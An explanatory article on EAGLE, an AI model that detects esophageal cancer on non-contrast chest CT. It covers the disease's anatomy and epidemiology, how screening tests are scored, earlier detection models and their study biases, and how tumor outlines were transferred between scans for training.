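# AI detection of esophageal cancer on routine chest CT scans

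## Esophageal cancer, chest CT and how a test is scored

EAGLE (Esophageal AI-Guided Malignant Lesion Evaluation) is an AI system that searches chest CT scans for cancer of the esophagus, the tube between the throat and the stomach. DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, announced it on 24 September 2026 together with Sichuan Cancer Hospital, Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center and other institutions, and the team published its results in *Nature Medicine*. EAGLE works on non-contrast CT scans, which are made without injecting a dye to make vessels and tumors stand out. Gefen (2026) reports in *AI spots esophageal cancer on CT scans months before diagnosis* that EAGLE detected 90% of the esophageal cancers in a test on patients from eight medical centers. People whom it flags still need an endoscopy, an examination of the esophagus with a camera on a flexible tube, and a laboratory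 test of a tissue sample before they can be diagnosed, as the business reporter 申 points out in *不插管的食管癌筛查，达摩院从一张肺部CT开始*.

### The esophagus and its two cancers

The esophagus is a muscular tube about 25 centimeters long. It runs down behind the windpipe and the heart, passes through the diaphragm and opens into the stomach. Between swallows it is closed, with its inner surfaces touching. Its wall is about 4 millimeters thick, according to the figure used for reading CT images in *Selection of dilution material for non-iodinated iodine as an oral contrast agent* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

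That thin wall has four layers. The innermost is the mucosa, which consists of a surface sheet of flat cells called the epithelium, a little connective tissue and a very thin strip of muscle. The next layer is the submucosa, which is loose and rich in blood and lymph vessels. The third is the thick muscle that pushes food downward, and the outermost is the adventitia, connective tissue that attaches the esophagus to the structures around it. The esophagus in the chest lacks the smooth outer membrane that covers most of the digestive tract, so a tumor that has grown through the muscle meets little resistance before it reaches the windpipe or the aorta.

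Doctors stage the depth of a tumor by these layers:

- **T1:** the tumor has grown into the deeper mucosa (T1a) or the submucosa (T1b).
- **T2:** it has reached the thick muscle.
- **T3:** it has reached the adventitia.
- **T4:** it has grown into a neighboring structure such as the lining of the lung, the diaphragm, the aorta or the windpipe.

The T number describes only the tumor's depth. N describes spread to lymph nodes, M describes spread to distant organs, and the overall stage combines all three. A T1b tumor is shallow but can still have reached the lymph nodes, because the submucosa has many lymph vessels.

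Two main types of cancer arise in the wall of the esophagus. Squamous cell carcinoma starts in the flat cells of the epithelium. Adenocarcinoma starts in gland-forming cells, usually near the stomach. Of the 510,910 cases worldwide in 2022, 82.6% were squamous cell carcinomas and 16.0% were adenocarcinomas, according to *Global incidence of esophageal cancer by histological and anatomical subtypes* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The age-adjusted rate of squamous cell carcinoma is highest in Eastern Asia, at 7.2 new cases per 100,000 people a year, compared with 0.85 in Northern America. The rate of adenocarcinoma is highest in Northern Europe (3.2) and lowest in South-Eastern Asia (0.34). The countries with the highest rates of squamous cell carcinoma are Malawi, Bangladesh and Mongolia, while the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have the highest rates of adenocarcinoma.

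Smoking and a diet low in fruit and vegetables raise the risk of both squamous cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma. Alcohol contributes to squamous cell carcinoma, while obesity and chronic acid reflux contribute to adenocarcinoma. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which people who drank their tea at 60°C or above had a 41% higher risk of squamous cell carcinoma than those who drank it cooler. Squamous cell carcinoma is declining in 13 of the 14 world regions Zhong and colleagues examined, and adenocarcinoma is rising in 13 of the 14.

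This split is a practical problem for anyone building a detection tool. Han and Liu (2026) warn in *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* that a marker or screening program tuned to one of the two cancers may not work for the other. They mainly discuss blood tests and swallowed sponges, but the warning seems just as reasonable for a system that learns from images, since the two tumors also tend to occur in different parts of the esophagus.

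Both cancers develop gradually. In squamous cell carcinoma, tobacco, alcohol, heat or other irritants damage the epithelium, and some of its cells begin to grow abnormally. Pathologists call this dysplasia and grade it as mild, moderate or severe. EAGLE also looks for high-grade intraepithelial neoplasia, a precancerous lesion in which severely abnormal cells are still confined to the surface layer. Once these cells break through the membrane under the epithelium, the lesion counts as an invasive cancer, initially a T1 tumor.

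Many precancerous lesions do not become cancer, at least not for years. In one cohort that Han and Liu describe, 15.5% of people with severe dysplasia or carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells through the full thickness of the epithelium) developed squamous cell carcinoma over a median of 8.5 years, compared with 4.5% of those with moderate dysplasia and 1.4% of those with mild dysplasia. Adenocarcinoma has a different precursor, Barrett esophagus, in which years of reflux cause intestine-like tissue to replace the normal lining. In a nationwide cohort, people with Barrett esophagus but no dysplasia had a yearly cancer risk of about 0.12%.

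### How many people it affects

There were about 511,000 new cases of esophageal cancer and 445,000 deaths from it worldwide in 2022. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimates, which are slightly lower, at 494,320 new cases and 441,994 deaths in 2024. On these figures, it is the 13th most common cancer but the seventh most common cause of cancer death. For every ten people diagnosed in a year, about nine die of the disease that year, though the two groups are not the same people. More than 70% of cases and deaths are in men.

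China has by far the largest share of cases and deaths. For 2022, *Trends and future burden of major digestive system cancers in Jiangsu Province* gives 224,000 new cases and 187,500 deaths in China, about 44% and 42% of the world totals. For 2024, the Global Cancer Observatory's *China* (2026) gives 200,541 new cases and 172,055 deaths, or about 41% and 39%. Chinese coverage of EAGLE tends to round the country's share up to about half, as both 申 and 凤凰网's *阿里达摩院发布食管癌AI模型* (2026) do.

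Some of the decline since 2022 is probably real. Xinhua's *China sees drop in common cancer incidence amid all-round prevention, control efforts* (2026) cites China's National Cancer Center as reporting that incidence and mortality from esophageal cancer have been falling by around 4.5% a year. But the 2024 counts are estimates made by applying rates from regional cancer registries to the whole population, so small changes between editions are weak evidence of a trend.

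Incidence also varies widely within China. 申 lists the high-incidence areas as Henan, Hebei and Shanxi around the Taihang Mountains, the Huai River basin, and parts of Sichuan, Guangdong and Fujian, and reports much higher rates in the countryside than in cities. Wang Qifeng, a radiation oncologist at Sichuan Cancer Hospital who worked on EAGLE, links this to a local taste for scalding food and tea.

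About 70% of Chinese patients already have intermediate or advanced disease at diagnosis, when the chance of a cure is much smaller. This is largely because the esophagus can stretch and a shallow tumor does not obstruct it, so most people feel nothing until the tumor has narrowed the passage. According to 申, patients usually go from first feeling something stuck in the throat to being able to swallow only liquids in about half a year.

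### Why endoscopy is the standard test, and whom it misses

Early esophageal cancer causes no symptoms, so finding it means examining people who feel well. The accepted method is upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a tube about one centimeter thick through the mouth, inspects the lining of the esophagus on a screen and takes a tissue sample from anything suspicious. When screening for squamous cancer, the doctor often sprays the lining with an iodine solution, which stains healthy epithelium brown and leaves abnormal patches pale. The main advantage over any scan is the tissue sample, which lets a pathologist determine whether a patch is inflamed, precancerous or malignant.

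Han and Liu cite a pooled analysis in which endoscopy detected 94% of squamous disease and correctly ruled it out in 92% of people without it.

China does not have enough endoscopy capacity to screen everyone at high risk. Official estimates in 申's report put that group at over 100 million people, while the country performs about 30 million upper endoscopies a year. Even if every one of those went to a person at high risk, a single round of screening would take more than three years, and in practice many go to people with stomach complaints. Capacity is slow to expand because an endoscopist needs three to five years of training. One examination takes 20 to 30 minutes, so an endoscopist working eight hours without a break can do 16 to 24 a day. The areas with the most esophageal cancer often have the fewest endoscopists.

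Many people also don't want an endoscopy. An ordinary one costs 200 to 300 yuan, but most people prefer to be sedated, which costs around 1,000 yuan. Wang told 申 that even his parents and relatives were afraid of the tube. In a 2025 article about DAMO's stomach-cancer model, the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, quoted the surgeon Cheng Xiangdong as saying that fewer than 30% of patients in China were willing to have an endoscopy when a doctor advised it. Cheng was speaking in a DAMO video that promoted an alternative, so the figure is best taken as a clinician's impression. Han and Liu, who have no product to promote, also describe poor uptake, even among people who know they are at high risk.

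A cheaper first test would be useful even if it only picked out the people most likely to need an endoscopy.

### What a chest CT records

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions while the X-ray tube circles the patient. Detectors on the far side measure how much of the beam gets through. From these measurements a computer calculates how strongly each small block of tissue, called a voxel, weakens the beam, and displays the result as a stack of gray cross-sections. The unit is the Hounsfield unit:

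HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

Here μ is how strongly the material weakens the beam. Water has a value of 0 and air −1,000. Fat is near −100, muscle is around 50, and dense bone can exceed 1,000. CT is therefore very good at separating bone from muscle, and both from the air in the lungs. It is much worse at separating two soft tissues, and a tumor in the wall of the esophagus has nearly the same value as the healthy muscle beside it.

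A contrast scan makes a tumor easier to distinguish from the tissue around it. Staff inject an iodine-based dye into a vein before the scan. Iodine absorbs X-rays strongly, and a tumor usually takes up the dye in a different amount or at a different speed from the surrounding tissue. The injection requires a needle, more staff time and extra care with patients whose kidneys work poorly, and it occasionally causes an allergic reaction. Hospitals use non-contrast CT freely because it avoids these drawbacks, but the reader must then rely on natural differences in density and the shape of the organ.

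Low-dose CT is a non-contrast chest scan that uses less radiation, and doctors use it to screen for lung cancer. Fewer X-rays reach the detectors, so the image is grainier. The random noise in a voxel is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the dose, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise. A lung nodule is still easy to see because it is a solid spot surrounded by air and differs from its background by hundreds of Hounsfield units. The esophagus contrasts much less with the tissue around it, so noise obscures it more easily.

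A chest CT shows the esophagus at any radiation dose, because the scan has to cover the lungs from top to bottom and the esophagus runs the same distance between them. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, the scans extended from the upper opening of the chest to the top of the stomach. Only the short stretch of esophagus in the neck may lie above the first slice. A scan ordered only to view the lungs therefore also gives the radiologist a nearly complete view of the esophagus, with no extra radiation.

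Opportunistic screening means looking for a disease in a scan that was made for another reason. Arnon Makori, head of imaging at the Israeli hospital group Assuta, gave Gefen the example of lung screening, where the same images can also show calcium in the arteries of the heart or a loss of bone density. Wang has seen patients arrive at county hospitals no longer able to eat, and has then found in their records a chest CT, taken for pneumonia two years earlier, that already showed a thickened esophageal wall. At the time, the patient had not mentioned trouble swallowing, and the radiologist had looked at the lungs.

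China produces more than 100 million non-contrast CT scans a year, so the scans needed for opportunistic screening already exist. Unlike a screening program, however, this approach reaches only people who have had a scan, so it would not help a farmer in the Taihang Mountains who has never had one.

### How to score a test

Any such search is judged by a few measures, and an example with invented figures makes them easier to follow. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, 20 of them have esophageal cancer, and a test gives these results.

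| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

**Prevalence** is the share of tested people who have the disease, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. This number matters most to someone who has just tested positive.

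A test with 90% sensitivity finds nine in ten cancers, but people often take the figure to mean that nine in ten positive results are cancers. In the table, almost three quarters of the positive results are false alarms, because healthy people far outnumber people with cancer.

Prevalence controls this directly:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

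Han and Liu apply the formula to a test with the same sensitivity and specificity as the one in the table. If 0.5% of the people tested have the disease, the positive predictive value drops to about 8.3%. If 0.1% have it, the value is about 1.8%, or more than 50 positive results for each cancer detected. At that lower prevalence, raising specificity from 95% to 99% brings the value back to about 8.3%. For a rare disease, a few percentage points of specificity can matter more than a few points of sensitivity.

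Filling in such a table also requires knowing who has cancer, including among the 933 people the test did not flag. Researchers have to examine those people by endoscopy or follow them long enough for a missed tumor to become apparent. If they do neither, they will count the two people with missed cancers as cancer-free and overestimate the test's sensitivity.

Most AI systems calculate a score for each scan, and their developers choose a threshold above which the system reports a positive result. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms, so a single pair of sensitivity and specificity figures describes the system at only one threshold.

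The **AUC**, or area under the curve, summarizes the model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every patient scores higher than every healthy person. The 20 patients and 980 healthy people in the table form 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the patient scores higher in 18,620 of them.

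The AUC compares patients with healthy people in pairs, so it does not reflect how rare the disease is. When a disease is rare, a model with an excellent AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. The AUC also depends on which patients the researchers chose. Han and Liu note that many early-detection studies report high AUCs after comparing people with known cancer to people without it, and that these values often overstate how well a test will work in people with no symptoms.

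## Why early tumors are hard to see on CT, and what earlier attempts achieved

申 reports that before EAGLE, specialists generally thought it almost impossible to find early esophageal cancer on a non-contrast CT scan. Much of the difficulty comes from the organ itself, and some comes from the way radiologists read chest scans. Several research groups still built detection models, and in 2024 one of them reached 90% sensitivity, the same figure that press reports later gave for EAGLE.

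### A closed tube that keeps moving

In the upper chest, the esophagus lies against the back of the windpipe, with the aorta on its left and the azygos vein on its right. Below where the windpipe divides, it runs directly behind the left main airway and the left atrium of the heart (Marini, Desai and colleagues, *Imaging of the oesophagus*, 2017). Blood and muscle have similar Hounsfield values, so on a scan taken without dye, a radiologist can tell the esophagus from the aorta or the heart only where a little fat separates them.

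On a cross-section, the closed esophagus usually appears as a small gray oval, and nobody can see where one side ends and the other begins. A bubble of air makes the wall easier to see but also stretches it thinner, so the same healthy esophagus can look thick in one slice and thin in the next. Swallowing, talking, breathing and the heartbeat also change its shape, and the scan records a single moment. Guo Guangyu, an algorithm specialist at DAMO, compared the task to looking for a small ball of lint on a wrinkled trouser leg. Wang Qifeng told 申 that the pancreas is easier in this respect because it is a solid organ and an abnormal growth in it may produce its own signal.

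When doctors suspect esophageal disease, they can prepare the patient for the scan. Marini and colleagues recommend an injected dye and a contrast drink just before the scan to outline the inside of the esophagus. A patient who has a non-contrast scan of the lungs gets neither.

The voxels are also large compared with an early tumor. *Machine learning model based on enhanced CT radiomics for the preoperative prediction* describes a typical setup, in which the scanner divides a field 350 millimeters wide into 512 columns and cuts the chest into slices 5 millimeters thick. Each voxel measures about 0.7 by 0.7 by 5 millimeters. Marini and colleagues put the healthy wall at under 3 millimeters, slightly less than the figure Xu and colleagues used, so the wall is about four voxels thick. The epithelium is thinner than a single voxel, so a lesion still confined to it can't appear as a separate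 object and shows up only if the wall around it swells, stiffens or changes shape.

Early esophageal tumors can be hard to see even with an endoscope. *Endoscopic Findings of 100 Early-Stage Esophageal Cancers* (Monnier, Fontolliet and Ollyo, 1994) found that most of the 100 early squamous cancers were barely visible or invisible. Some were only flat red patches. Endoscopes have improved a great deal since then, and iodine staining helps, but CT does not record color.

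### How thick is too thick

Radiologists look for a thickened esophageal wall. They usually treat anything over 5 millimeters as abnormal, a limit Wang Qifeng also cites. To see how tumors compare with this limit, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Esophageal wall thickness on CT scans*, measured the thickest point of the tumor in 1,102 patients about to have surgery for squamous cell carcinoma, then sorted the measurements by how deeply pathologists found the tumor had grown.

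| Depth of tumor | Average wall thickness on CT | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| T1 | 4.9 mm | 2.6 mm |
| T2 | 8.1 mm | 2.3 mm |
| T3 | 12.4 mm | 3.6 mm |
| T4 | 18.6 mm | 4.4 mm |

The average T1 tumor was thinner than the limit, so roughly half would probably have passed as normal. The share is likely higher among all early cancers, because doctors can remove the shallowest ones through an endoscope, and those patients never enter a surgical series.

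A lower limit would catch more of these tumors, but also many harmless conditions. In *CT evaluation of thickened esophageal walls*, Reinig, Stanley and Schabel (1983) counted every wall over 3 millimeters as thickened and found thickening in 35% of 200 consecutive chest scans. Only half of those cases were esophageal cancer. That still means more than one in six of the people scanned had the disease, which suggests that the hospital scanned many patients with known or suspected cancer.

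Reflux, infection and radiotherapy can all inflame and thicken the wall. Varices (swollen veins) look like a thickened wall when they contain no dye. Leiomyomas, benign tumors of smooth muscle, look similar. Normal thickness also varies along the esophagus, and men generally have slightly thicker walls than women.

Idrees, Khan and Khan (2024), in *Endoscopic Significance of Incidental Upper Gastrointestinal Wall Thickness Detected on Computed Tomography*, reviewed 50 patients in Lancashire, England, whose CT scans had shown unexpected wall thickening, mostly in the esophagus. Endoscopy found cancer in four patients, three of whom already had warning signs such as weight loss or anemia. It found nothing wrong in another four, while 29 had an inflamed esophagus or stomach, or a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm.

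The share of patients found to have cancer differs greatly between hospitals. Idrees and colleagues cite an American series with one cancer among 126 patients and a Turkish one with 53 among 144. The American team excluded patients with symptoms that suggested cancer, which explains some of the gap. The Turkish team suggested that an asymmetric wall more than 13.5 millimeters thick pointed strongly to a malignant tumor. This sign may well be reliable, but judging by the measurements of Wang and colleagues, a tumor that thick has usually reached T3 or T4.

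CT is also considered poor at detecting early adenocarcinoma, the other main cancer of the esophagus. *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) guidance on monitoring*, which covers Barrett esophagus and early adenocarcinoma, reports that its committee agreed CT has very low accuracy for stage 1 tumors because they are so small. The committee based this on clinical experience, not a measured miss rate.

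### Cancers that radiologists had overlooked

A radiologist who is checking the lungs may not notice a visible thickening of the esophagus, as with the old pneumonia scans that Wang Qifeng found. *Detection of Incidental Esophageal Cancers on Chest CT by Deep Learning* (Sui, Ma and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of missing a tumor. The radiologist may never notice it, or may see the thickening and dismiss it as normal.

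Sui and colleagues, at a hospital in Changchun in northeastern China, built a model to catch such cases. They used scans from 141 patients with esophageal cancer and 273 people without it, put 70% of them into training and kept the rest for a first test. A neural network called VB-Net performed the segmentation, which means that it marked the voxels belonging to the esophagus. The program then calculated how far each point x inside the outline lay from the nearest point b on its edge:

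d(x) = min |x − b|

In a round cross-section of radius R, the average distance from the points inside to the edge is R/3, so a wider esophagus gives a higher average. The model reported cancer if this average exceeded a threshold. Width can stand in for wall thickness because nearly all of the width of a collapsed esophagus is wall.

The program discarded any slice in which air filled more than 20% of the esophagus, because air would spoil the measurement. It also excluded 2 centimeters at each end, where the wall is naturally thicker. But this removed the stretch next to the stomach, where many adenocarcinomas arise.

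In the first test, the model reached 88.8% sensitivity and 90.9% specificity, with an AUC of 0.96. Sui and colleagues then tested it on a harder set of scans, made up of 52 cancers that their hospital's radiologists had missed and pathologists had later confirmed, 24 of them T1, and 48 scans of people without cancer. Sensitivity fell to 69% (36 of the 52 cancers) and specificity to 61%.

The model's errors followed from its reliance on wall thickness. Of the 16 cancers it missed, ten were too small to thicken the wall, and it could not use the wall's texture, blurring of the surrounding fat or a swollen lymph node nearby. Its 28 false alarms were 14 leiomyomas, 11 inflamed areas and three cases of varices. Sui and colleagues counted suspicious sites rather than patients, so the 61% is not quite a specificity in the usual sense.

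Three radiologists with five to seven years of experience also read the 100 scans. Without being told to look for esophageal cancer, they found 25–31% of the tumors. After 30 days they read the scans again, with boxes around the sites the model had flagged, and found 75–81%. Their specificity hardly changed, from 75–78% to 74–75%.

This is an impressive gain, but radiologists had already missed all of these tumors, so 25 to 31% is not the rate at which they normally find esophageal cancer on CT. Some of the improvement also probably came from the boxes drawing the readers' attention to the esophagus in general. With the boxes, the readers found about 40 of the 52 cancers on average, while the model alone had marked 36, so they must have found at least four that it missed. A third reading, in which the radiologists were only told to check the esophagus, would have separated the effect of added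 attention from that of marking specific tumors, but the study did not include one.

By looking at the scans themselves, the readers also reduced the model's 28 false alarms to an average of 16.

### Ninety percent sensitivity in 2024

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2024) used more data in *Esophageal cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*. They trained their model on 397 patients with cancer and 250 healthy people from Zhongshan Hospital's Xiamen branch, then tested it on 100 patients and 100 healthy people from the main hospital in Shanghai.

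Their model also began by outlining the esophagus, using nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network. After removing the air, the program measured the diameter and wall thickness at many points along the esophagus. It then calculated how much these measurements varied within the upper, middle and lower parts. They vary little in an evenly thick esophagus, but a tumor makes one stretch differ from those around it. A decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no rules, used this variation to classify each part as containing a cancer or not.

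The method depended on outlining the esophagus accurately. The model's outlines had an average Dice coefficient of 0.875. This measure is twice the overlap between two outlined volumes divided by their sum, so 1 is a perfect match. On a round esophagus 15 millimeters across, an outline drawn 1 millimeter too wide all around would score about the same, and a typical T1 tumor adds only about 2 millimeters to the wall. Human outlines were not obviously better. When the study's three radiologists each outlined the same ten scans, the median Dice coefficient for each pair of radiologists ranged from 0.80 to 0.89.

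In the test, the model found 90 of the 100 cancers and wrongly flagged 12 of the 100 healthy people. Lin and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.890, but this is the average of the sensitivity and specificity, as it is for any test that gives only a yes or no. It therefore doesn't show how the model would perform at other thresholds.

Three radiologists read the same scans alone, and again with the model's results after a gap of three months.

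| | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with model | Specificity alone | Specificity with model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | 90% | – | 88% | – |
| Radiologist 1 (5 years' experience) | 86% | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Radiologist 2 (5 years' experience) | 78% | 96% | 87% | 95% |
| Radiologist 3 (13 years' experience) | 95% | 96% | 91% | 97% |

The most experienced reader, working unaided, did better than the model. With the model's help, the second radiologist's AUC rose the most, from 0.820 to 0.955, while the other two improved from 0.855 to 0.910 and from 0.930 to 0.965. All three also produced fewer false alarms with the model, whereas the number hardly fell for the readers in Changchun.

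Radiologists working alone found 78 to 95% of the cancers in the Shanghai test but only 25 to 31% in the earlier study, mostly because the tumors differed. Of the 100 cancers in the Shanghai test, 79 were T3 or T4 and only five were T1.

The model, too, detected deeper tumors more reliably. It found 76 of the 79 T3 and T4 tumors (96%), but only 13 of the 20 T1 and T2 tumors (65%). Lin and colleagues did not know the depth of the remaining tumor. In a 77-year-old man, the model detected a T1 cancer that the radiologists had missed, based on a slight change in wall thickness. It missed another T1 cancer in a 62-year-old man, whose tumor was still within the mucosa and very close to the stomach.

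Lin and colleagues suggest that better segmentation may be why they improved on the 69% reported by Sui and colleagues. But they tested their model mostly on advanced cancers, while Sui and colleagues used cancers that radiologists had missed. The newer model's 65% on T1 and T2 tumors is no better than the older model's result, although 20 tumors are too few to rank the two models.

### Twelve false alarms per 100 healthy people

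Before EAGLE, a model could therefore already find 90% of a group of esophageal cancers on non-contrast CT. False alarms were the larger obstacle to using such a model on the public. If the Shanghai model examined 100,000 people, 100 of whom had the disease, it would find 90 of them but also flag about 12,000 people without cancer. Doctors would have to perform about 134 endoscopies for each cancer they found. Nine of the 12 false alarms in the study were inflammation of the esophagus, which a patient may want to know about but rarely justifies an urgent search for cancer.

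In *Effective Opportunistic Esophageal Cancer Screening Using Noncontrast CT Imaging*, Yao and colleagues (2022) extended nnU-Net with self-attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of a scan to one another. They also trained it to separate cancers from benign tumors. On 180 patients, it detected tumors with 93.0% sensitivity and 97.5% specificity, while four doctors averaged 75.0% and 83.8%.

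Those figures include benign tumors as correct detections, so they are not directly comparable with the Shanghai ones. A false-alarm rate of 2.5% in a group this size also means four people at most, so one or two more false alarms would have changed the rate noticeably. Still, the result suggests that 12 per 100 was not a limit set by the scans themselves.

Contrast dye did not give earlier models a clear advantage. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 model for contrast scans that reached 71.7% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a 2023 model with 87% and 92%. The patients differed between studies, so it is hard to tell how much the dye contributed. The 2021 model was more accurate overall than two radiologists but slightly less sensitive, according to a review by Lin, Song and colleagues (2025), *Future prospects of deep learning in esophageal cancer diagnosis and clinical decision*. For detection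 on CT, that review covers only this model and the ones from Changchun and Shanghai.

### Why small, selected studies flatter a model

The mix of tumors can decide the result before anyone runs the model. Overall sensitivity is the sensitivity for each stage, weighted by how common that stage is among the patients. With the Shanghai model's results of 65% for T1 and T2 and 96% for T3 and T4, a group in which four out of five tumors were shallow would give:

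0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 96% ≈ 71%

The model's sensitivity has dropped by almost 20 percentage points, although the model is unchanged. Screening is meant to find small tumors, but hospitals mostly diagnose tumors that are already large enough to cause symptoms.

The choice of people without cancer matters just as much. For their second test, Sui and colleagues included some people whose doctors had ordered a scan for chest pain or worsening trouble swallowing. Such people often have an esophageal problem even when they don't have cancer. Specificity fell from 91% to 61%, although the switch to counting sites may account for part of that. Both teams also excluded poor-quality scans and cancer patients who had another disease that thickens the wall. A hospital running a model on its daily scans would have to handle all of these cases.

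Patients and healthy volunteers can also differ in ways unrelated to a tumor. In the first dataset from Changchun, 134 of the 141 cancer patients were men, compared with 132 of the 273 people without cancer. The cancer patients were also older on average. Men have slightly thicker esophageal walls, so the imbalance makes it somewhat easier for a model that measures thickness to separate the two groups. The Shanghai test had 90 men among its 100 cancer patients and 55 among its 100 healthy people. Flagging every man and no woman in that test would have given 90% sensitivity and 45% specificity. The model's specificity was much higher, but a fairer trial would have matched the two groups by age and sex.

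The positive predictive value was 88% in the Shanghai test, compared with less than 1% in the group of 100,000 described above, because half the people in the Shanghai test had cancer. Only two of the 100 Shanghai cancers were adenocarcinomas, so detection of that type remains almost untested.

The results are also uncertain because the samples were small. With 88 correct results among 100 healthy people, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 80% to 93%, so the true number of false alarms could be from 7 to 20 per 100. For the 13 of 20 shallow tumors that the model found, the interval is about 43% to 82%. Even a model that flagged none of 100 healthy people could have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team needs to test at least 300 people without cancer and get no false alarms.

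## How EAGLE was trained and how it reads a scan

A detection model learns from scans on which someone has already marked the tumor, but doctors can't mark early esophageal cancer on non-contrast CT because they can't see it. According to 申, this was the first difficulty DAMO's team ran into, and the team solved it by taking the tumor's position from the patient's other examinations.

An outline of the tumor marks which voxels the cancer label applies to. A chest scan of 60 slices has nearly 16 million voxels, and a tumor of one cubic centimeter fills about 400 of them. Pathology reports could have supplied a simpler label for the whole scan, cancer or no cancer, and a network can in principle learn from that alone. But it may instead learn to detect something else that cancer patients tend to share, such as a smoker's lungs or the settings of one hospital's scanner.

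### Borrowing the tumor's position

The team started with reports from endoscopy, surgery and pathology, which gave each lesion's location to within about a centimeter. Endoscopists usually record how far a lesion is from the patient's front teeth. In an average adult, the esophagus begins about 15 centimeters from the teeth, passes the point where the windpipe divides at about 25 and meets the stomach at about 40. A lesion reported at 30 centimeters should appear in the slices about 5 centimeters below the point where the windpipe divides. People vary in height and the endoscope doesn't run quite straight, so the report only narrows the search to a short stretch of the esophagus, and it doesn't show the tumor's edges.

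Radiologists who specialize in the esophagus, already knowing which stretch to inspect, then outlined the tumor on a contrast scan, where the dye makes it easier to distinguish. Finally, a computer used registration to transfer the outline to the same patient's non-contrast scan. 凤凰网 quotes the DAMO algorithm specialist Yao Jiawen as calling this pairing an innovation. It was new mainly for the esophagus, since DAMO had already trained its pancreatic cancer model, PANDA, on outlines transferred from contrast scans (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*).

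Two doctors labeled each case separately, and a third with eight years' experience reviewed the cases on which they disagreed. This catches slips and differences in judgment, but it is less useful when a lesion is invisible even with dye, as a precancerous lesion confined to the epithelium may well be. Both doctors then have to rely on the same endoscopy report, so they can agree on an outline that is a centimeter off.

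The method also limits EAGLE's training set to cancers that doctors had already found, because each patient needs a confirmed diagnosis and both kinds of scan. A missed tumor can be labeled only if the patient is later diagnosed and someone goes back to the old images.

### How registration works

A registration program keeps one scan fixed and looks for the movement of the other that gives the best match. If F is the fixed non-contrast scan, M the contrast scan and T a map of how far each point of M has to move, the program searches for the T with the lowest cost:

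cost(T) = mismatch(F, M moved by T) + λ × roughness(T)

The first term falls as the two images line up. The second rises when neighboring points move in very different directions, which stops the program from badly distorting the image to get a better match. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Programs often use mutual information to measure how well the two scans line up. It is high when the gray values in one scan predict the values at matching points in the other, even if the paired values are far apart. Subtracting one image from the other would work poorly here because the dye turns the aorta from a muscle-like gray to bright white.

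Rigid registration moves the whole scan as one block, using three shifts and three rotations. It works well for the skull but less well for the chest, where the organs change shape between scans. Deformable registration lets each region move by its own amount. Once the program has found the best T, it applies it to the radiologist's outline to place the outline on the non-contrast scan.

*Transferring thrombus labels from CTPA to non-contrast CT* (Gong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately this works in the chest. It tested four methods for transferring the positions of blood clots in the lungs, checking how well the heart and lung vessels lined up in 40 patients. The right-hand column below gives the distance that 95% of boundary points stayed within, averaged over patients.

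| Method | Overlap (Dice) | Boundary error (95th percentile) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rigid | 0.632 | 5.9 mm |
| Elastix (deformable) | 0.819 | 3.4 mm |
| ANTs (deformable) | 0.732 | 7.9 mm |
| Demons (deformable) | 0.692 | 6.5 mm |

All three deformable methods improved the overlap, but two had larger boundary errors than rigid registration. A warp can fit most of a structure better while moving part of it further out of alignment. The conditions were also close to ideal, because the patients had both scans one after the other on the same machine without getting up.

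An error of 3.4 millimeters matters much more for a small tumor than for a large one. Suppose a tumor is a sphere of radius r and the transferred outline lands a distance d away from it. The overlap is then:

Dice = (4r + d)(2r − d)² / (16r³)

A shift of 3.4 millimeters reduces the Dice coefficient to 0.87 for a tumor 40 millimeters across and to 0.51 for one 10 millimeters across. In the smaller tumor, about half of the outline then covers healthy tissue. Label transfer is therefore least accurate for early tumors, where the team needed it most.

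### Where it can go wrong in the esophagus

The esophagus is probably harder to register than the heart. The patient may swallow between the two scans, so the esophagus may be closed in one and contain an air bubble in the other. The points inside the bubble then have no counterpart, but the program still has to match them to some position. The heartbeat also presses on the lower esophagus, and a deeper breath stretches it by pulling the diaphragm down. *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm* (2021), a paper on liver cancer, also mentions movement and breathing as common reasons why scans of one patient fail to line up.

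The esophagus can slide along the aorta and the spine, so two points a few millimeters apart may move in different directions. The penalty on roughness also makes the program blur this into a gradual shift, which puts the esophageal wall slightly out of place. There are few visible edges to match inside the wall, so the program fills in the movement there from the airways, vessels and bones nearby.

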